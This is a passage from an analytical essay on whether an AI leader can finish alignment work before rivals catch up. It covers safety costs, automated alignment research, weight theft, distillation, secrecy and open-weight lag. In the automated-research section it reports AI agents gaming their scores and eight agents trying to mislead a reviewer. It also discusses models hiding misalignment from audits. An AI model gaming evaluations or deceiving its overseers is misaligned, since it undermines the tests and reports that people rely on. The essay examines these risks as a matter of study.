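### One-off and permanent costs

The investment needed for safety can also change as a technology becomes more powerful. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this with what he calls a safety tax function. Let C be the total investment in a technology's capabilities, and S the total investment needed to keep it safe at that level. If both are measured in the same unit, such as researcher-years, the safety tax is S/C.

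Some problems require a one-off investment. Once builders know how to make fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings than the inventors had in mind. Computer security requires permanent investment, because every new kind of system gives attackers new ways in. A problem can also require a large investment for a while and then a smaller one. The hypothetical figures below show the investment in safety that each kind of problem requires, with the tax in brackets.

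| Capability investment | One-off cost | Permanent cost | Temporary peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| 400 | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) | 100 (25%) |
| 800 | 40 (5%) | 160 (20%) | 110 (14%) |

Developers who would accept a 14% tax may refuse a 40% one, so how high the tax peaks matters a great deal. How long the peak lasts also matters, because an agreement to accept a 40% tax is easier to keep for three months than for three years.

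T is also longest at the peak. In the last column, a project that moves from 100 to 200 has to add 75 units of safety work. If it can do 100 units a year and did none of this work in advance, it needs an extra nine months. This assumes the work can be divided among its staff. If some of it consists of long chains like those in Soares's example, T is longer, even though the tax is the same.

The required investment also depends on how much risk people accept, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk. The curves lie close together for a problem that engineers understand well, because a little redundancy adds a lot of safety, but they may be far apart for AI. The leading project might then need months to reach Yudkowsky's 25% chance of success and years to reach 95%.

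Cotton-Barratt expects the effort needed for safety to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems can do less harm, and people can still check most of their work. By the time developers build much stronger systems, they should have trustworthy AI to do most of the safety research for them. In between, the systems are too capable for people to supervise easily, and the AI available to help is not much better than human researchers. He also thinks AI is unusual because a particular advance, such as a good automated researcher, can suddenly change how much effort safety takes.

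If he is right about the peak, a short T for the first AGI is only partly reassuring. The leader would have an aligned AGI before its rivals had an unaligned one, but the period when alignment takes longest would still be ahead.

### Aligning an early AGI with existing methods

Some researchers expect T to be short for early AGI. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares the first attempts to align such a system to a child learning to bowl. The child aims poorly, but barriers along the gutters keep the ball in the lane. Developers can likewise start with an imperfect method if they have enough ways to catch its failures.

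The developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with methods they already use, such as rewarding the answers that people prefer. They audit it at several points by examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and reading its written reasoning. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and return to training if they find a serious warning sign.

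The essay's hypothesis is that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that the resulting model will very probably be aligned. T would be roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the time each one takes. Five attempts of three weeks each would take 105 days, slightly longer than the longest recent lead between American laboratories. Three attempts would take 63 days, which is shorter than some of those leads but not all.

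The evidence for the hypothesis was that developers had released many models without finding deep conflicts with their intentions. In 2025, Anthropic knew of essentially no case of naturally arising misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from models weaker than an AGI, and it would not include a model that successfully hid its misalignment.

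Each failed attempt also makes the tests less reliable, because developers keep changing the model until it passes. Suppose that every new version is still misaligned and has a 1% chance of passing all the tests. The chance that at least one passes is about 5% after five attempts and about 40% after fifty. The essay acknowledges this problem and suggests that a developer with excellent and varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three tests could fail after a handful of attempts.

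The essay also concedes that alignment may turn out to be enormously slow and expensive even at this level. An attempt could mean discarding much of a costly training run, and the plan then works only if competitors and regulators allow the time. The plan also does not extend to systems that reason much better than people. Such systems may be harder to align with existing methods and may find ways past the tests that no human tester would think of. The plan therefore covers the approach to Cotton-Barratt's peak but perhaps not the peak itself. Anthropic hopes that aligned early AGIs will do much of the research needed for what comes next.

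Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, suggests another way to reduce the cost. A developer could use very expensive, very safe AI agents for the few tasks that might lead to catastrophe, and ordinary agents for everything else. Companies already do something similar when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, the whole system costs about 10% more. The saving depends on keeping that share very small, because at 1% the system costs about twice as much.

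This makes a safe system cheaper to run, and a competitor is more likely to accept a 10% increase in cost than a 100-fold one. It shortens T less, because someone must first develop very safe agents, whatever they cost. Developers also need to know which tasks are dangerous. Gooen includes the development of leading AI models among the dangerous tasks, and delay in that work would hurt a leader most.

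### AI systems as alignment researchers

The most direct way to shorten T is to have AI systems do the alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise an AI more intelligent than themselves. The researchers used a scale on which 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

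Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On one set of mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

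Other teams have assigned agents to correct a model's faults. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with very little human help. A larger test followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

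For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and shared the score with all five agents.

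The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If training raised a model's result on a test from 0.6 to 0.8, the method scored 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to a perfect result of 1. The program combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

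For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements were partial; in additional runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

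Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and improve their methods and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some scores were probably lucky. A more informative result is that giving agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

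The experiment closest to real development used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scored 72%. If a weaker model can do most of this work in two and a half days, T could be very short for the faults the score measures.

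However, the early version had already received some alignment training. The score also covered only the ten failures, and it came from the same kind of test that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. Nobody checked whether the gains would last through further large-scale training on other tasks. The gap between teacher and student was only 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

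Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had merely resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that try harder.

The experiment measured work for which somebody had already written a good test. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments and training particular systems from conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt expects AI agents to be able to do much of the experimental work soon. He counts test design as conceptual research, although it is often the hardest part of an experiment. If Soares is right about where the long chains of work are, most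 of them are in conceptual research.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that automating alignment research could even make developers stop it too early (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*). AI agents that are not trying to sabotage the research will still make some judgments that people are bad at checking, such as whether a model that passes a test will also be safe in other situations. If people train the agents by rewarding work that looks right, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

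Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may all miss it one time in five. AI agents that share weights and training data are likely to share mistakes. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI developer might already have released the dangerous model by then. The leader would then think T was over when it was not. The same objection applies to Anthropic's bumpers if the audits have a common weakness.

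Automation can therefore shorten T a great deal even if it barely speeds up one part of the work. For example, T might be 18 months, made up of 12 months of experiments followed by six months of conceptual work. If AI systems do the experiments 12 times faster but don't speed up the conceptual work, T falls to seven months. If they do the experiments 100 times faster, T is still just over six months.

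AI systems also speed up work on capabilities, where success is usually easier to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly for this reason, especially if serious failures appear only in tasks that last for days. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress, according to *AI #193*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. In the earlier illustration, the second laboratory was 12 months behind, so a T of seven months would be short enough. If that laboratory also used AI researchers and caught up twice as fast, it could build an unaligned AGI after six months.

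## Copying by rival companies and intelligence agencies

A follower can also catch up by copying the leader's ideas, code, weights or model outputs. How much of the lead this removes depends heavily on what the follower copies.

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky ranked the ways a company can handle a discovery by how much they reveal. The company can keep the result internal, announce and demonstrate it, publish a paper on how to get it, release the code, or release the trained model. Each step reduces the time outsiders need to repeat the work, and so the time left before AGI. Each step also brings the researchers more prestige, which gives them a reason to reveal more. Yudkowsky was writing about publication, but a thief or a talkative employee can reveal just as much.

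In this invented example, a follower with as many computers as the leader is 12 months behind. It needs seven months to find out which methods work, three for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and two for post-training (the later rounds that refine the model).

| What the follower obtains | Finding methods | Pretraining | Post-training | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
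| Nothing | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 months |
| News that the result is possible | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 months |
| A paper on the method | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 months |
| Code and full training instructions | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 months |
| Many of the model's outputs | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 months |
| The weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | Almost none |

Even with complete code, the follower still has five months of training to do. If it has only a quarter of the leader's computing power, pretraining takes 12 months instead of three, and the follower is 14 months behind.

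*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, explains that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computers, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although a thief who lacks them may sell it to someone who has them. Some of the necessary knowledge is also tacit. Experienced engineers may know what to do when a training run goes wrong without having written it down.

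Stolen ideas can still save a lot of time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Stealing a year's worth of new methods would help a follower about as much as tripling its computing power. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, described earlier, each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, so tripling it is worth about five. Five months is probably too high for a close follower, which will have already discovered or read about some of the methods.

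A thief with the weights can skip all of this work, but it has only the current model. If the leader builds a better one four months later, the thief falls behind again unless it steals the new model too or has learned to build its own. It can infer only some of the leader's methods from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some ideas strategically more valuable than any single model, because a developer can use them in several generations of models.

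This matters less if the stolen model is already an unaligned AGI, since one is enough for the argument to hold. A leader that won't run its AGI until it has finished the alignment work must also keep the weights safe throughout T. A longer T therefore increases the chance of theft as well as the chance that a follower builds its own AGI. If the chance of theft were 5% a month, for illustration, it would be 37% over nine months and 60% over 18.

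### How well laboratories protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five-level scale usually used for this kind of security. Security at each level should withstand an attacker with roughly the resources shown here.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
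| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and the laboratory's own staff | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The most capable states can carry out more than 100 of the standard operations in the fourth row each year. A laboratory at level 3 is therefore exposed to these states even if they have many higher-priority targets.

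Outsiders know little about which levels the laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said before giving an estimate that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic did announce stronger protection for its weights, closest to level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The protection was aimed at criminals and other attackers without state backing, and Anthropic said it did not expect to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

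Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, was more pessimistic in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said security staff at the leading companies had told him that the Chinese government had probably penetrated their systems already and could take whatever it really wanted. They saw their job as making theft difficult. His account is second-hand and over a year old, and security staff have good reason to assume the worst, but they were better placed than outsiders to know.

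Level 5 may be years away. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and it describes protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. Protecting ideas at that level would be even harder. Weights are large files that a laboratory can keep in a few guarded places, whereas ideas are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They consulted 20 experts, who consistently gave the highest priority to threats that work through people. These include spies and employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

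### Thefts proven in court

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up an AI company in China. Economic espionage is a more serious charge than theft because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

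Secrets also pass between American companies. Anthony Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars, then left to start his own firm, which Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

Neither man was convicted of taking the weights of a leading model. The material Ding took would help a developer use many chips efficiently, but the developer would still need the chips. Prosecutors in such cases also don't have to prove that anyone built a better system with the stolen material. The convictions are good evidence that insiders steal AI secrets, but not of how many months a competitor gained.

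### Distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation uses answers from a rival's model, so it requires no stolen files. A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Reuters that a developer short of computing power can get repeated use out of one expensive query, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to industry.

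Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in other countries use it too. The dispute is about its scale, how Chinese companies gain access to American models, and how much distillation has contributed to their own models.

In February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities. It estimated that they had used more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges, according to The Insider's *White House accuses Chinese creators of Kimi K3* (2026, in Russian). *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memo that entities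 based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of accounts to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy replied that China's development came from its own effort and international cooperation.

By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. In a joint advisory that month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and made their development significantly faster. The advisory is careless in places, listing GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

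Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the most disputed case. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to make K3. Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained a good deal of Claude's writing, but that writing could have come from conversations with Claude that people posted on the public web.

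Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to changes in its architecture. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the US accusation of IP theft, and that some stressed K3's technical innovations. Both explanations could be partly true, since a developer can improve its model's architecture and also train it on a rival's answers.

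It is well established that Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models. The number of exchanges is an allegation based on the American companies' own records, and those companies benefit if their government restricts their competitors. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

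It is harder to say how much distillation shortens the lead. If the Institute for Progress's explanation for why China is about seven months behind instead of 13 is right, distillation removes up to six months, compared with one month in the illustration above. Other advantages of being second may account for part of the difference, but good outputs can also show a follower what to aim for, which saves it some research.

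Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects defences against distillation to affect mostly post-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he predicted that they would soon affect the intermediate models that some Chinese laboratories release between flagships. He expected limits on computing power to hinder the large pretraining runs for flagships more than these defences would.

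American defences against distillation improved during 2026, which provides a rough test of how much distillation helps rivals. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, and expects this to become 12 or more if it loses all access to computers abroad. An American rule has restricted the supply of those computers since 19 November. Between releases, a developer's lag grows by a month every month, so with a 12-month interval Moonshot would be about six months further behind just before a release than it is at that point now.

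These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the new rule makes it hard to separate the effects of the safeguards and the computers. Still, the reports fit Chan's view that distillation cannot replace pretraining. The safeguards may also be incomplete. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that it may be simple enough to stop developers from questioning a model directly, but much harder to stop them from buying other people's conversations with it.

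### The Soviet atomic bomb

The best-known theft of a strategic technology, that of the American atomic bomb, saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Others at the laboratory also passed on information.

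The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. A committee of the US Congress had concluded in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. By Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union would have needed five or six years without spies, so espionage removed between a fifth and a third of the American lead. These figures are plausible because the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in 1951, two years after testing its copy of the American bomb.

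Before the Soviet Union could use Fuchs's description, it had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Its physicists also had to check what he had sent, partly because their superiors feared that the Americans were planting false information. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to build its own bomb, even though it had most of what Yudkowsky's scale covers short of the finished product. Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked, and the US government had published an official account of how its scientists made it.

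The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage works fairly well for stolen ideas, with computers in place of plutonium. It probably understates how quickly today's thieves could benefit, because the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry almost from nothing, whereas a Chinese laboratory seven months behind already has chips and experienced staff and could use a stolen method at once. It probably also overstates how long the theft would help them, because a bomb design remains useful for years, while a rival may discover an AI method independently within weeks.

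Soviet atomic espionage is a poor analogy for the theft of an AI model's weights. A spy who stole an entire atomic bomb would have had one bomb, and his country would still have needed plutonium to make another, whereas a thief with a model's weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow. The Soviet case therefore gives no reason to think that a leading AI project would keep most of its lead after its weights were stolen, as the theft in the AI 2027 scenario also illustrates.

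### The case for closure

Closure is a project's practice of keeping its results, code and weights from outsiders and from staff who do not need them. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017, lists closure as one of six requirements for a good AGI project. Such a project should be able to confine its work to a trustworthy group and leave it unpublished by default. A separate requirement is security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency from getting the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.

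He explained in the 2021 chat why ordinary company secrecy would not be enough. If 150 employees knew an idea, and every system administrator could reach the code and the models, he expected some of them to tell outsiders about it over a beer and others to copy it once a crisis became visible. He therefore wanted each person to know only what their work required.

Yudkowsky also wanted companies to change what they reward, because a researcher who must publish to be promoted will publish even if the result brings AGI closer for everyone. He suggested that DeepMind let researchers work in small closed groups and give them internal credit for discoveries that never leave the group. He doubted that everyone would accept this arrangement, but thought that unusually thoughtful researchers might if it did not harm their careers.

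Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also centre their recommendations on need-to-know access, but take no position on which ideas a company should protect. They consider the first two levels of protection cheap. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on travel and communication. These measures would change researchers' daily work, and some might be impossible without a government's help.

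Strict closure therefore takes away some of the lead time it protects. A 10% slowdown would set the leader back a little over a month each year. A laboratory two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose more than half its lead in a year, unless closure slowed the rival as well. That would be a small loss if closure prevented the theft of an AGI's weights.

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy can also hide a danger from people who could help. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicts that developers will keep the first AGI a closely guarded secret for some months because they fear public alarm, faster competitors and being shut down by the government. Meanwhile, he expects them to use it to build more powerful systems. A few dozen people will have to find out whether those systems are aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials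 will decide which warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that is more capable than people in most fields and that this group believes is aligned. The group would be in a hurry and would have reasons to believe it had not taken a terrible risk. It would also hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak information. If the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have enormous power, and he does not trust even well-meaning people to give it up.

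Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy for much the same reason as Yudkowsky. He thought openness would start an intense race, which somebody careless would win. He changed his mind because he came to believe the race was happening anyway and competitors were already going about as fast as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

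Secrecy may therefore lengthen the time alignment work takes (T) as well as the leader's lead (L). Suppose secrecy gives the leader three more months before a rival catches up, but the lack of outside reviewers adds six months to the alignment work. The leader is then three months worse off. If the lack of reviewers adds only one month, the leader is two months better off. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, but the fewer people a project has working on alignment, the more it would probably gain from outside help.

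Kokotajlo now wants something between secrecy and full openness. A company would tell the public what its best systems can do and publish its reasons for thinking them safe. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it uses internally. The model weights would stay secret.

On Yudkowsky's scale, a company that followed this plan would announce and demonstrate its results without publishing the method. A competitor would learn that an AGI was possible, which would help it little if it was already working as fast as it could or had spies in the company. Otherwise, the announcement could make it hurry, as Kokotajlo once feared. He now admits that openness will help some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this drawback.

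His plan would also give distillers more chances. Some of the 10,000 people questioning the best models could pass the answers to a competitor, and the company would have to distinguish their questions from those of honest researchers deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Stricter monitoring would help, but it would also discourage some of the research the access is meant to allow.

Another objection, from a commenter on Kokotajlo's essay, is that the people who choose the system's goals hold the power even if the public knows what is happening. By default these are the company's leaders, though the president may take control from them if he learns of the system in time. Publicity would then do little to spread power, but more people could still examine the system for signs of misalignment before it became too capable to control.

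## Rebuilding by small laboratories and hobbyists

Small laboratories and hobbyists can catch up with a leading AI project without stealing from it. Another developer may release an open-weight model with the same abilities. Researchers may find ways to get the same result with less computing power, and computers keep getting cheaper. If these trends continue, more and more people will be able to build an AGI, even if the leader protects its weights perfectly.

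### Bergal's conditions and Yudkowsky's time limit

Bergal's conditions for a world in which very many people can build unsafe AGI first, listed at the start, concern the difficulty of safe AGI, the role of software, individuals' computing power, and secrecy. She thought the danger would be greater if unsafe AGI extends existing techniques more straightforwardly than safe AGI does, or if outsiders are willing to go as far as extortion to get information from researchers.

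Whether small laboratories and hobbyists can rebuild a leading project's system depends largely on whether progress comes mainly from better software or from more computing power. If it comes from software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, a published idea helps a hobbyist nearly as much as it helps Google. If it comes from computing power, a hobbyist who knows everything Google knows still cannot train Google's models, because they cannot copy its data centres.

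Bergal also worried that companies would keep publishing their work, because secrecy makes it harder to recruit talented people. The leading American laboratories now keep the weights of their best models private, so secrecy has been easier to maintain than she feared. However, several Chinese developers release their models' weights, and one good open-weight model is enough for a hobbyist.

Yudkowsky thinks the same trends set a deadline that restraint by the largest actors can only postpone. He argued that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build an AGI. It doesn't help if the largest actors build only weak, harmless systems, because more actors will later be able to build a stronger one, and he expects one of them to do so.

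The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose that a training run for an unaligned AGI costs C today, that better methods divide the computation it needs by a each year, and that the price of computation falls by a factor of h each year. After t years the run costs C/(ah)ᵗ, so somebody with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(ah) years.

If ah stays above 1, every budget is eventually large enough. This is why Yudkowsky thinks only a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software would lift the limit. Calculating a date requires estimates of a, h and C, and nobody knows C for an AGI.

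### Running, modifying and training a model

Hobbyists can run models they could never train. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, its open-weight model of January 2026. A gaming computer doing 100 trillion operations a second nonstop would need about 1,800 years to complete that training. Running a finished model takes so much less computation that a gaming computer can answer questions immediately, provided the model fits in its memory.

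Modifying a finished model also takes little time or hardware. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, AI agents retrained a small open-weight model in about half an hour on one chip. The agents were trying to make the model behave better, but the same kind of training can make a model behave worse. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Half an hour of training won't turn a weak model into an AGI, but it might be enough to remove the safeguards from an AGI whose weights somebody had released.

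A weak actor could therefore get an unaligned AGI by waiting either for a stronger developer to release one or for training to become cheap enough to build its own. These two waits would differ greatly in length.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are four months behind covers January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It compared the models by recalculating its capabilities index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

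This test is lenient, because a model that is probably still worse can pass it. If Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The stricter figure is also closer to the lag implied by the 8-point gap Epoch measured, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The lag may be even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. One comparison found that the lag was almost twice as long on private tests. But people running private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting would make a model look worse than it is. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch's own test, which asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA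 furniture.

More direct measurements exist for one dangerous skill, hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warns against extending this figure to other abilities.

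AISI used two kinds of test. In one, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for people with some technical background to problems that require deep expertise. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

The other kind of test is a simulated company network that a model has to break into on its own. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was also seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no active defenders.

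The safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat them. Open-weight models do not seem to have done so quickly. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that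 K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that it helped with attacks without objecting. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the hacking lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. These figures give no sign that the lag is still shrinking, but they don't prove that it has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

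### What fits on a gaming computer

The best open-weight models are usually too large for a home computer. Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate for models that run on a single graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. These models matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch first calculated how large a model the card can hold. Compressed weights take up a little over half a byte each, and the card also needs memory for the text the model is working on and for supporting software. That leaves room for about 40 billion weights on an RTX 5090 and 27 billion on the older RTX 4090. The calculation assumes fairly short texts. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it answers needs more than twice as much working memory, so by the same arithmetic the RTX 5090 could hold only about 25 billion weights.

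Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the best models of any size, and measured how many months the first lagged behind the second. The average lag was 6.3 months on a general index of benchmarks, a little over seven months on two sets of exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on a set of hard science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

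Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. That could be why the lag is longest where people judge the answers. The data also stop in August 2025, before AI agents that work for hours became common. A model that runs on a graphics card and answers exam questions as well as last year's best model may still be a poor substitute for it in a long task, especially one that requires many copies working together.

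### How quickly training gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computation a fixed level of performance needs. An early measurement used AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match its performance with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year.

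Estimates for language models are higher, and they differ a great deal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models on one scale. They then assumed that a model's capability is

C = k log F + b,

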